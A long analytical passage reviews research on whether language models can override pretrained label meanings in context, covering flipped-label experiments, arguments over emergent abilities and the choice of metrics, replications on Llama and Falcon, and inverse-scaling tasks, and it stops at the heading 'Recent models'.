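Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, ran a similar experiment on models that outsiders could download. They distinguish two abilities. In task recognition, a model works out from the demonstrations which familiar task it faces, then answers from its prior. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the demonstrations. They define pure task recognition by the equation

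$$P(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = P(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side gives the model the inputs paired with their labels, and the right side gives it the same inputs and labels without showing which label goes with which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing has no effect on the answer.

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. One had correct labels and one had random labels, both with ordinary wording such as "The sentiment is positive". The third had abstract labels (numbers, letters or symbols) and no wording that revealed the task. They randomly reassigned the abstract labels to the classes for every prompt because they had found that models associate "0" with "negative". This controls for label bias better than always using "Foo" for the same class.

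They tested the four GPT-3 models and ten base models from Meta: six OPT models with 350 million to 66 billion parameters and four LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion. Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations in total.

With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest models beat guessing, ada by about 10 points and OPT-350M by about 5. With abstract labels, small models did about equally badly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved with more. The largest models did worse with abstract labels than with random ones when given few demonstrations, but clearly better when given 32. Pan and colleagues conclude that task recognition is present at every size and that task learning appears with scale.

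The benefit of size again depended on the task. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more steeply with model size on sentiment datasets than on datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. OPT's results also varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

Pan and colleagues found that davinci and OPT-66B, given 16 demonstrations, did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. In Wei and colleagues' tests, davinci lost a lot of accuracy when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar". The two studies used different datasets, labels and prompt wording, so either set of results might depend on one of these details. Davinci's failure in the 2023 paper is therefore weak evidence that it can't learn new labels. In Pan and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-65B, which is far newer than davinci but about a third of the size, still scored lower with abstract labels than with correct ones.

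Random labels are also an imperfect measure of task recognition because they can mislead a model that uses them, as they did GPT-J in Yoo and colleagues' tests. If larger models recognize tasks better but are also more easily misled, the two effects could cancel out and produce the flat line that Pan and colleagues found. Pan and colleagues add that a model might learn abstract labels by relating them to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced kind of task recognition.

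### Do the two abilities compete?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured task recognition and task learning during pretraining. They tested six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and five other models with about 2 to 7 billion. For each model, they used 16 checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final version. They used the same 16 datasets as Pan and colleagues, with random labels to measure task recognition and symbols as labels to measure task learning.

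They count two successive checkpoints as showing competition when one accuracy rises and the other falls, each by more than one percentage point. The intensity of competition is the fall divided by the rise. If task learning improves by 4 points while task recognition worsens by 2, the intensity is 0.5.

Competition appeared in every model they examined. It occurred in 37.5% of the intervals between successive checkpoints for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and in 56.25% for MiniCPM-2B. These figures don't show that gains in one ability cause losses in the other, because two accuracies that fluctuate independently will also move in opposite directions about half the time.

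Across eleven models, those with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels. The correlation was −0.591, just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Within the Pythia family, competition began earlier in larger models but was less intense on average, except in the 1-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity for both abilities.

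Combining checkpoints gives better evidence that the abilities develop separately. Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, the one best at task recognition and the one best at task learning, with weights based on how well each had done. The pair reached 56.25% accuracy across the datasets, compared with 44.55% for Pythia-1B alone and 51.74% for Pythia-12B. The small model had evidently been better at each ability at some point in pretraining than its ordinary score suggests.

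### Learning a new label is easier than overriding an old one

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues flipped the labels, so their experiments don't test whether a model can override its prior knowledge. Wei and colleagues used both unrelated and flipped labels, so they could compare how often the same models followed each kind.

Models almost always did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones. The gap was widest in medium-sized models. For example, it was 74 points on film reviews for text-curie-001, which scored 94% with "Foo" and "Bar" in the table above. If the gap was calculated from that same score, the model followed the flipped labels on only about 20% of the reviews.

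A simple model, which is not in the paper, shows how this can happen. The margin is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. Suppose the demonstrations add 2 nats to the margin and the ordinary meaning of the words shifts it by 3 nats. The margin is then $2 + 3 = 5$ with normal labels, $2$ with unrelated labels and $2 - 3 = -1$ with flipped labels. The language model follows the demonstrations in the first two cases and its prior in the third.

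In a larger model, the demonstrations might add 5 nats and the prior from the words' meaning might be 4 nats. The margin with flipped labels is then $+1$, so the model overrides its prior even though that prior is stronger than the smaller model's. In a very small model, the demonstrations might add almost nothing, so it would do badly with both unrelated and flipped labels. The gap between performance with unrelated labels and with flipped labels would then be widest in mid-sized models, as Wei and colleagues found.

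Under these assumptions, a test with unrelated labels measures only what the model learns from the examples in the prompt. A model that fails this test on a task it can otherwise do is unlikely to follow flipped labels on that task, but one that passes may still rely on its prior knowledge when the labels are flipped.

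## Do the 2023 results show a sudden ability caused by size?

When every label in the prompt was flipped, text-davinci-002 and PaLM followed the flipped labels on most test items. Wei and colleagues called this an emergent ability of scale because it appeared only in large models. That description is right only if size explains why some models flipped their answers and others didn't, and if the ability could not have been predicted from the smaller models' results.

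There are no known public peer reviews of the paper. Wei and colleagues posted it on March 7, 2023 and revised it the next day. They thank Sewon Min, the first author of the random-label study, for detailed suggestions but don't describe them. The main objections come from details in the paper and from a wider dispute about whether emergent abilities are real.

### A 175-billion-parameter model that counts as small

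Davinci has an estimated 175 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues class it as small because of how it behaved with flipped labels. They conclude that large models lose little accuracy in the experiment with unrelated labels, and add in a footnote that they consider davinci a small model there too.

This makes the argument partly circular. If a model counts as large only when it behaves like the large ones, the claim that only large models override their priors can't be wrong. But if "large" means parameter count, davinci shows that 175 billion parameters are not always enough.

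The best reply is that the threshold size may differ between model families, as it did for GPT-3 and LaMDA in arithmetic. GPT-3's threshold for overriding priors might be above 175 billion parameters. The comparison among the PaLM models also doesn't depend on how anyone classifies davinci.

But if the threshold differs between model families, it must depend on something besides the number of parameters, and training is the obvious candidate. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that LLaMA-13B can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, despite using less computation in training. They attribute the better score to more training text and better filtering. So davinci may have failed because its training was weak for its size.

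### One base model behind two results

Wei and colleagues assumed that the InstructGPT and Codex models, whose sizes were not public, increase in scale "for some scaling factor". But in GPT-3, the words from ada to davinci stand for sizes, while the number at the end of a later model's name is a version. The names text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 differ only in version, as do code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, so the models in each pair may be the same size.

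In an online index for researchers, OpenAI explained how these models were related. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), which cites the index, describes text-davinci-002 as based on code-davinci-002. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same account and adds that text-davinci-001 is based on davinci. OpenAI tuned both text models by the same method, using answers written by people and model answers that had received the top quality rating. The two models therefore differ in their base model, and the newer base, code-davinci-002, was trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text.

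The models text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 come from the same pretraining, so anything unusual about its data or methods could affect both results, and the two are not independent evidence. The largest models in the InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM families therefore represent only two lines of pretraining, one at OpenAI and one at Google.

It's also unclear whether code-davinci-002 was any larger than davinci:

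- *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) lists both at 175 billion parameters, though OpenAI had not published the sizes.
- *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) compares a Codex model with davinci by average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Codex did better on code (0.46 against 0.63) and davinci on Wikipedia pages (2.25 against 2.71). The smaller curie was well behind on both. The paper concludes that Codex and davinci have comparable capacities, although loss is only an indirect guide to size.

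If the two base models are the same size, size can't explain why davinci stopped at chance while text-davinci-002 fell to 22.5%, so the difference would have to come from training.

Wei and colleagues were more cautious when they studied instruction tuning. They declined to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether tuning was the only difference or even whether the base models were the same. The same doubt applies to comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 to learn about size.

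In their defense, "scale" often includes training data and computation, and the phrase "some scaling factor" could include these. A newer model could therefore have greater scale without having more parameters. But on that reading, the OpenAI results would show only that something about newer models makes them better at overriding priors.

### What the three PaLM models can show

The three PaLM models provide much better evidence because they differ only in size. If a larger one reverses its answers and a smaller one doesn't, the extra parameters are probably the reason.

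Size is not enough by itself. Flan-PaLM-540B has as many parameters as PaLM-540B, but instruction tuning kept its accuracy from ever falling below chance.

Testing only three sizes also makes it hard to tell how suddenly the change happens. PaLM-62B is about eight times the size of PaLM-8B, and PaLM-540B is almost nine times the size of PaLM-62B. A steady decline in accuracy between 62 and 540 billion parameters would look the same in this experiment as a sudden drop at 300 billion.

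There is also only one model of each size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that when researchers repeat training with the same settings but different random seeds, the results can fall into two clusters, with some runs acquiring an ability and others not. If overriding priors works like this, part of the difference between two PaLM models could be due to luck.

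A larger model trained on the same text uses more computation and usually reaches a lower pretraining loss, which means it predicts text better. The PaLM results therefore can't show whether a model needs more parameters to override its prior knowledge, or whether lowering the loss by other means would be enough.

### How precise are the accuracies?

Wei and colleagues used 100 test items per task. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ items is

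$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

when $p$ is 50%. So a model that guesses at random will typically miss 50% by about 5 percentage points. Averaging over $T$ tasks divides this error by $\sqrt{T}$, provided that the errors on different tasks are independent. A range of about two standard errors either way covers 95% of cases.

| Measurement | Standard error | 95% margin |
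|---|---|---|
| One task | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| Average of five tasks (PaLM) | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Average of six tasks (OpenAI models) | 2.0 points | ±4.0 points |

The main results easily pass this test. PaLM's 31% is more than eight standard errors below chance, and text-davinci-002's 22.5% is more than thirteen.

Results for single tasks are much less certain. The flipped-label experiment covers 102 combinations of model and task (twelve OpenAI models on six tasks and six Google models on five). If every model had guessed at random, about two of the 102 scores would still have been below 40%. The standard error of the difference between two models on one task is about 7 points, or somewhat less if both models answered the same items. A 10-point gap between neighboring sizes could therefore be chance.

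Averaging also doesn't correct for the choice of tasks. If a model's accuracies with flipped labels had a standard deviation of 20 points across the six tasks, the estimate of its average accuracy on other tasks of the same kind would have a standard error of about $20/\sqrt{6}$, or 8 points. The unusual results on SUBJ suggest that such differences between tasks are real.

Samples of this size are enough to show that some models override their priors. It is harder to tell whether the ability appears suddenly, because that depends on small differences between models of neighboring sizes.

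### A smooth change can look like a jump

Even perfectly precise accuracies could make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha < 0$$

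Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-L(N)}$, which also rises smoothly. If an answer has five tokens and counts only when all five are right, the score is about $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models. When they required the whole answer to be right, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, improvement was smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance on the strict measure, though previous results had suggested they couldn't do the task at all.

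Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. In Google's LaMDA models, jumps on the second measure disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They also created apparent jumps in image models by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

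Flipped-label accuracy works like the choice between options, since a small shift in probability can change which label wins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the general idea as

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

where $Z_s$ is a continuous score for a model of scale $s$, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $A_s$ is the measured ability. For flipped labels, $Z_s$ can be the margin in favor of the demonstrated label. The threshold is zero, because the model follows the flip whenever the demonstrated label is more probable.

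In a hypothetical series of five models of increasing size, the mean margin rises in equal steps from −1 to 1 nat. Each model's margins on individual test items are normally distributed around its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nat. The share of items on which a model follows the flipped labels is $\Phi(\mu/0.5)$, where $\mu$ is its mean margin and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

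| Model | Mean margin | Items that follow the flip | Average probability of the demonstrated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | −1.0 | 2% | 28% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 16% | 38% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 84% | 62% |
| 5 (largest) | 1.0 | 98% | 72% |

Each step adds the same amount to the margin, but the share rises by 14 points in each of the first and last steps and by 34 in each of the two middle steps. If researchers tested only models 1, 2 and 5, they would see 2%, 16% and 98%, which would look like a sudden ability in the largest model. The average probability changes much more evenly.

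The change looks sharper when the test items differ less from one another. With the same mean margins, the five shares would be about 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100% if the standard deviation were 0.1, and 31%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 69% if it were 2.

A threshold can also hide changes in small models. Suppose a small model favors the ordinary label by 3 nats with normal demonstrations and by only 1.5 nats with flipped ones, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The odds for the ordinary label drop from about 20:1 to about 4.5:1, but the model still picks that label almost every time. Wei and colleagues write in their abstract that small models "ignore flipped labels". A flat accuracy curve can't establish that, because the flipped labels may have changed the probabilities without changing the answers.

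The overrides are real whether or not the margin rose smoothly, because a model gives different answers once its margin crosses zero. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some claimed emergent abilities come from the analysis, but they don't deny that language models can have such abilities. They didn't test flipped labels, and they couldn't query PaLM because Google had kept it private.

### Do jumps survive smoother measures?

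Du and colleagues give the most detailed reply. They trained more than 30 language models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They followed three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of training, and tested copies saved along the way on twelve datasets.

Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions or math problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to improve.

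The pattern on the two exam datasets remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they give a good reason not to count this as progress on the task. The questions have four options, and a model that gives each a probability of 25% gets a score of

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

where lower is better. A model that starts out confident and wrong can get down to 0.75 just by becoming unsure. The Brier score had not passed this level before the threshold, so the models still did no better than guessing.

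The same problem could arise with flipped labels. If a model raises the probability of the demonstrated label from 5% to 50%, the squared error falls from 0.90 to 0.25, but the model has only stopped relying on its prior without starting to follow the reversed mapping. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that researchers have to interpret any measure, continuous or not, against a baseline that fits the task. For flipped labels, that baseline is a margin of zero.

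Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They describe normalized performance, with guessing set to zero, as

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. This gives a bend in the curve and not necessarily a jump, and in their experiments performance climbed gradually after the bend. With a fixed amount of training text, larger models have lower loss, so a threshold in loss also looks like a threshold in size. But a smaller model could cross it with more training.

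If overriding priors follows this pattern, davinci might have failed because its loss was too high despite its size. But Du and colleagues didn't test flipped labels, so this is only a possibility. It would also be difficult to check across model families, because losses measured on different training texts aren't directly comparable.

Other researchers have looked for jumps during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks continuous properties of text from small models, such as word length and vocabulary. Several changed abruptly at the same point, which the paper takes as evidence of a real reorganization. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It cites studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions in continuous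 metrics, in losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

These findings show that the metric does not cause every jump. They are weaker evidence for a jump between model sizes, because many of them concern single training runs. A model could acquire an ability abruptly during training even if the ability's final strength increased gradually with model size.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) explains that some researchers use it for any ability a model has without being explicitly trained for it. Following flipped labels could count as emergent in that sense even if the ability grew gradually. Jason Wei and colleagues' stricter definition also requires that nobody could have predicted the ability from smaller models.

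*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under other metrics, on different parts of the data, with different prompts and when researchers examine the mechanism. The 2023 flipped-label result does poorly on these checks:

- Wei and colleagues measured only accuracy.
- On SUBJ, even the small models' accuracy fell.
- They varied the prompt format and the choice of label words only in the experiments with unrelated labels.
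- They left open why larger models should be better at overriding priors.

A better test would record the margin on each item in a model family with many closely spaced sizes and the same training. Researchers have since measured such margins in Qwen3, a family of open models. If the margin rises steadily toward zero as models grow, researchers could predict roughly when the answers will flip, so the ability would not be emergent in the strict sense. If the margin stays level across the smaller models and then rises, researchers could not predict the flip from those models, and changing the metric would not remove the effect.

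## Does the effect of size reappear in other model families?

In the 2023 paper, the best evidence about size came from three PaLM models, which Google kept private. Once Meta and others released large downloadable models, two studies repeated the flipped-label test on families with published sizes. In one, larger models again followed the flipped labels and smaller ones mostly didn't. In the other, larger models also tended to follow them better, but the researchers argued that even the largest had not overridden their priors.

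### Larger Llama models fall further

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested models of 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters from Meta's Llama families. They used both base models and chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The five tasks came from SUBJ and GLUE, a standard collection of language tests that includes SST-2. As in the 2023 experiment, they flipped an increasing share of the demonstrations' labels and scored the answers against the true labels.

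They used 1,000 test prompts per dataset, ten times as many as Wei and colleagues, and ran each evaluation with five random seeds. The standard error of a single run is at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5 in the 2023 paper.

With normal labels, the larger models did better. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models' accuracy stayed flat and seldom fell below chance, while the large models' accuracy fell much further. The average pattern was similar in the base models, or even stronger. Shi and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves, so it is hard to say what share of its answers each model reversed.

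Their prompts had 16 demonstrations in total, whereas Wei and colleagues used 16 per class, so the effect evidently doesn't require that many.

The comparison shares some weaknesses with the original. The small models did worse even with normal labels, so they had fewer correct answers to reverse. The sizes are too far apart to show how suddenly the change happens, since the largest model has more than five times as many parameters as the next. Meta's first two generations of Llama have no 3-billion-parameter version, so the smallest model presumably came from another group and may differ in its training as well as its size. Shi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and most of their paper is a mathematical theory of why size matters.

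Shi and colleagues describe flipped labels as noise and conclude that larger models are less robust. This interpretation makes sense when a quarter of the labels in a prompt are wrong, because a careful reader would discount the wrong ones. But when every label is wrong, a model that reverses its answers has learned a consistent rule, and Wei and colleagues count this as an ability.

To look for a cause, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, in two Llama 2 models. Over 100 prompts, the final layer of the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the final layer of the 70-billion-parameter model also attended to the irrelevant sentence. This fits the researchers' theory that larger models pick up more features of the input, including useless ones. But a model that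 is easily distracted isn't necessarily good at following a reversed rule, and attention in one layer doesn't show which information decides the answer.

### From no demonstrations to 140

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested ten models. They used three sizes of LLaMA, three of LLaMA-2, and both base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Falcon, a family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The nine datasets included SST-2, SUBJ and Financial Phrasebank.

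They also found a way to test every number of demonstrations in a single run, up to the limit of the model's input. A language model predicts each token of its input from the tokens before it. In a prompt full of labeled reviews, its prediction for the first label therefore uses no demonstrations, its prediction for the second uses one, and so on. LLaMA-2 had room for 140 film reviews, LLaMA for 66 and Falcon for 67.

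Kossen and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model could not give an invalid answer. They scored the answers against the flipped labels, so a perfect override gives 100%, whereas Shi and colleagues scored against the original labels.

The table shows how many percentage points lower each base model's accuracy was with flipped labels than with normal ones, at the largest number of demonstrations. A gap of zero means the model followed both kinds of labels equally well. Two datasets have more than two labels: AG News, which contains news articles in four categories, and Financial Phrasebank, which here includes its neutral label. For these, Kossen and colleagues moved every label one place along, so that "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business" and so on.

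| Model | SST-2 | SUBJ | Hate speech | Financial Phrasebank | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 34 | −3 | 26 | 15 | 47 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14 | 1 | 18 | 12 | 37 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 51 |
| LLaMA-7B | 22 | 3 | 27 | 36 | 64 |
| LLaMA-13B | 26 | 7 | 36 | 26 | 55 |
| LLaMA-65B | 15 | 8 | 14 | 27 | 50 |
| Falcon-7B | 49 | 39 | 20 | 34 | 63 |
| Falcon-40B | 15 | 17 | 20 | 36 | 58 |

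Each figure is an average over 100 runs, with a standard error of between 1 and 8 points. Comparing the smallest and largest model of each family on each task gives 15 pairs. The larger model had the smaller gap in ten pairs and the wider gap in four, with one tie. Four of the ten decreases are more than three times their standard error, while all four increases are smaller than theirs. So larger models tended to follow the flipped labels better, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the task.

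On the other four datasets, which ask about pairs of texts, small models could barely do the task with normal labels, so a gap near zero may only mean that a model was guessing in both conditions. On RTE, LLaMA's gap grew from 19 points at 7 billion parameters to 46 at 65 billion, probably in part because the larger model was more accurate with normal labels and its accuracy could fall further.

### Models of the same size can differ widely

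The scores of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B fell almost not at all when the labels on SUBJ were flipped, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that even small models follow flipped labels on that dataset. Both models could clearly do the task, because random labels lowered their scores by 36 and 40 points.

Falcon-7B is about the same size as LLaMA-7B and had almost the same number of SUBJ demonstrations (39 versus 37), but its gap was 39 points. Even Falcon-40B had a wider gap on SUBJ than LLaMA-7B. Size can't explain these differences, so something else about the models must matter too, most likely their training.

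The flip score that put the 2023 results on a common scale can do the same here. If $a$ is the accuracy with normal labels and $g$ is the gap, then for a task with two labels

$$f = 1 - \frac{g}{2a-1}$$

If each base model scored 95% on SST-2 with normal labels, the flip scores from the smallest model to the largest would be 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98 for LLaMA-2, 0.76, 0.71 and 0.83 for LLaMA, and 0.46 and 0.83 for Falcon. Text-davinci-002 averaged 0.84 over six tasks. LLaMA-2-7B would have reversed about six answers in ten, so the flipped labels did affect its answers.

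However, not every small model did better than guessing. Falcon-7B had a gap of 49 points, and since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, it scored at most 51% on flipped film reviews. The instruction-tuned version had a gap of 63 points, so it scored at most 37% and must have mostly kept to the ordinary labels.

### Choosing a label and being sure of it

Kossen and colleagues also measured how confident the models were. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the label it should choose, which with flipped labels is the flipped one. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels:

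$$H = -\sum_{y \in C} p(y) \ln p(y)$$

The table shows how far LLaMA-2 fell short of its results with normal labels, in log-likelihood and in certainty as measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. When the model considers every label equally likely, entropy is 0.69 with two labels and 1.39 with four. All figures are in nats.

| Model | SST-2, log-likelihood | SST-2, entropy | AG News, log-likelihood | AG News, entropy |
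|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, both gaps shrink as the models grow. On AG News, the entropy gap widens with size while the log-likelihood gap hardly changes.

Entropy is a poor measure of an override, because it doesn't show which label a model considers more likely. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 95% when the labels are normal. If it gives the flipped label 95% after the flip, it has completely overridden its prior, and if it gives the flipped label 5%, it has ignored the flip. The entropy is 0.20 in either case, the same as before the flip, so the entropy gap is zero. The gap would be largest for a model that gave each label 50% after the flip.

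The log-likelihood does distinguish these cases, so it is the better guide. On AG News, it suggests that the larger LLaMA-2 models followed the shifted labels no better than the smallest one, and at most slightly worse. The widening entropy gap therefore doesn't show that larger models rely more on their priors.

Either of two differences between the tasks could help explain why model size made a clear difference on SST-2 and none on AG News. AG News articles are long, so LLaMA-2 had room for only 45 of them, or about 11 per category, compared with about 70 film reviews per label on SST-2. Swapping two labels may also be easier than replacing each of four labels with the next one.

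Kossen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-2-70B film reviews and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. Log-likelihood got worse as soon as a fifth of the labels were random, while accuracy stayed fairly steady until the share reached 60%. Because random labels are often correct by chance, only about 30% of the labels were wrong at a 60% share. The flat accuracy curves of the small models in the 2023 paper could hide similar drops in log-likelihood.

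### What the dispute with Wei and colleagues is about

Kossen and colleagues found that as they added demonstrations, the models' predictions on flipped labels improved and then leveled off, at a lower certainty than on normal labels. They conclude that pretraining has "a lasting effect that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations". They add that their results don't support Wei and colleagues' claims that large models override their priors or that small models don't change their predictions.

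The disagreement about large models is partly about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues say a model overrides its prior when it chooses the flipped label. Kossen and colleagues expect a model that has overcome its prior to predict flipped labels as well as normal ones, in both accuracy and probability. On SST-2, LLaMA-2-70B was only 2 points less accurate with flipped labels (standard error 1.4), so there may be no real difference in accuracy. But its entropy was 0.17 nats higher (standard error 0.02), so although it overrode its prior by Wei and colleagues' definition, it did not meet Kossen and colleagues' standard.

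Results on AG News support Wei and colleagues' finding less well. LLaMA-2-70B scored 90% with normal labels, but when the labels were shifted, it chose the demonstrated label only about 39% of the time. That is still better than guessing among four labels. The 2023 experiment used only tasks with two labels, so its conclusion may not extend to more complicated label changes.

The two papers report conflicting results for small models. Wei and colleagues write that small models ignore flipped labels, but LLaMA-2-7B mostly followed them on film reviews. However, LLaMA-2-7B was given 140 demonstrations and PaLM-8B only 32, and the two models were trained differently. Nobody outside Google could check whether PaLM-8B would have followed the flipped labels with more demonstrations. Falcon-7B, which ended at or below chance on film reviews, behaved more like the small models in the 2023 paper.

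The leveling off also suggests that models don't add up evidence from examples as an ideal reader would. The ideal reader in the earlier example needed only 16 reversed labels to favor the reversed meaning and would be almost certain of it after 140, whereas the models remained uncertain. However, the limit on input length kept Kossen and colleagues from testing whether far more demonstrations would close the gap.

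They also tried explaining the flip in words. One instruction was that "negative means positive and positive means negative". This helped LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B on film reviews when the prompt had few demonstrations, but the advantage disappeared with more. The instruction had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2-70B.

In another experiment, the demonstrations switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through the prompt, or from flipped to normal. After equal numbers of each, the models tended to follow the kind that came last. The result of a flipped-label test can therefore depend on where the flipped examples appear. Wei and colleagues placed them at random, which should even out this effect on average.

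Two checks support the idea that the gaps come from the models' priors. In the first, Kossen and colleagues labeled film reviews "A" and "B", and models learned either assignment about equally well, more slowly than the normal labels but faster than the flipped ones. In the second, models had to identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of the researchers, which no model could have seen in pretraining. Swapping the two names hardly changed the LLaMA-2 models' accuracy, presumably because the models had no strong prior about which writing style belonged to which name.

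### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some other tests point in the opposite direction, with larger models relying more on what they learned in pretraining. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries and attributed four of those to a "strong prior", a conflict between the prompt and the training text. In three of these four tasks, the model has to choose between two answers:

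- Memo Trap asks for a changed version of a famous phrase. For example, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".
- Redefine gives a symbol a new meaning. If π is 462, its first digit is 4.
- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes.

On Memo Trap, most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues also remark that larger models would almost certainly do worse on true-or-false questions if the wrong answers were simply scored as correct. Flipped-label prompts differ from this case because they contain examples from which the model can learn the switch.

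In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on PaLM models, including the three later used in the flipped-label paper. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, still got worse on four, and improved on one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three tasks above, with the contest's standard prompt and with one added demonstration.

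| Task | Prompt | PaLM-1B | PaLM-8B | PaLM-62B | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | standard | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | one added demonstration | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | standard | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | one added demonstration | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Resisting Correction | standard | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | one added demonstration | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |

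The 1-billion-parameter model isn't a fair comparison, because Google trained it on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Among the other three, scores fall steadily with size only on Redefine with the standard prompt. A single demonstration raised PaLM-540B's score on that task by 25 points and PaLM-8B's by fewer than 4.

These results are compatible with the flipped-label findings if larger models have stronger priors and also learn more from demonstrations. The stronger priors can then make larger models do worse when the prompt contains only an instruction. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* similarly speculates that medium-sized models are good enough to do an easier, misleading task, such as completing the famous phrase, but only larger models can ignore it.

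### Recent models

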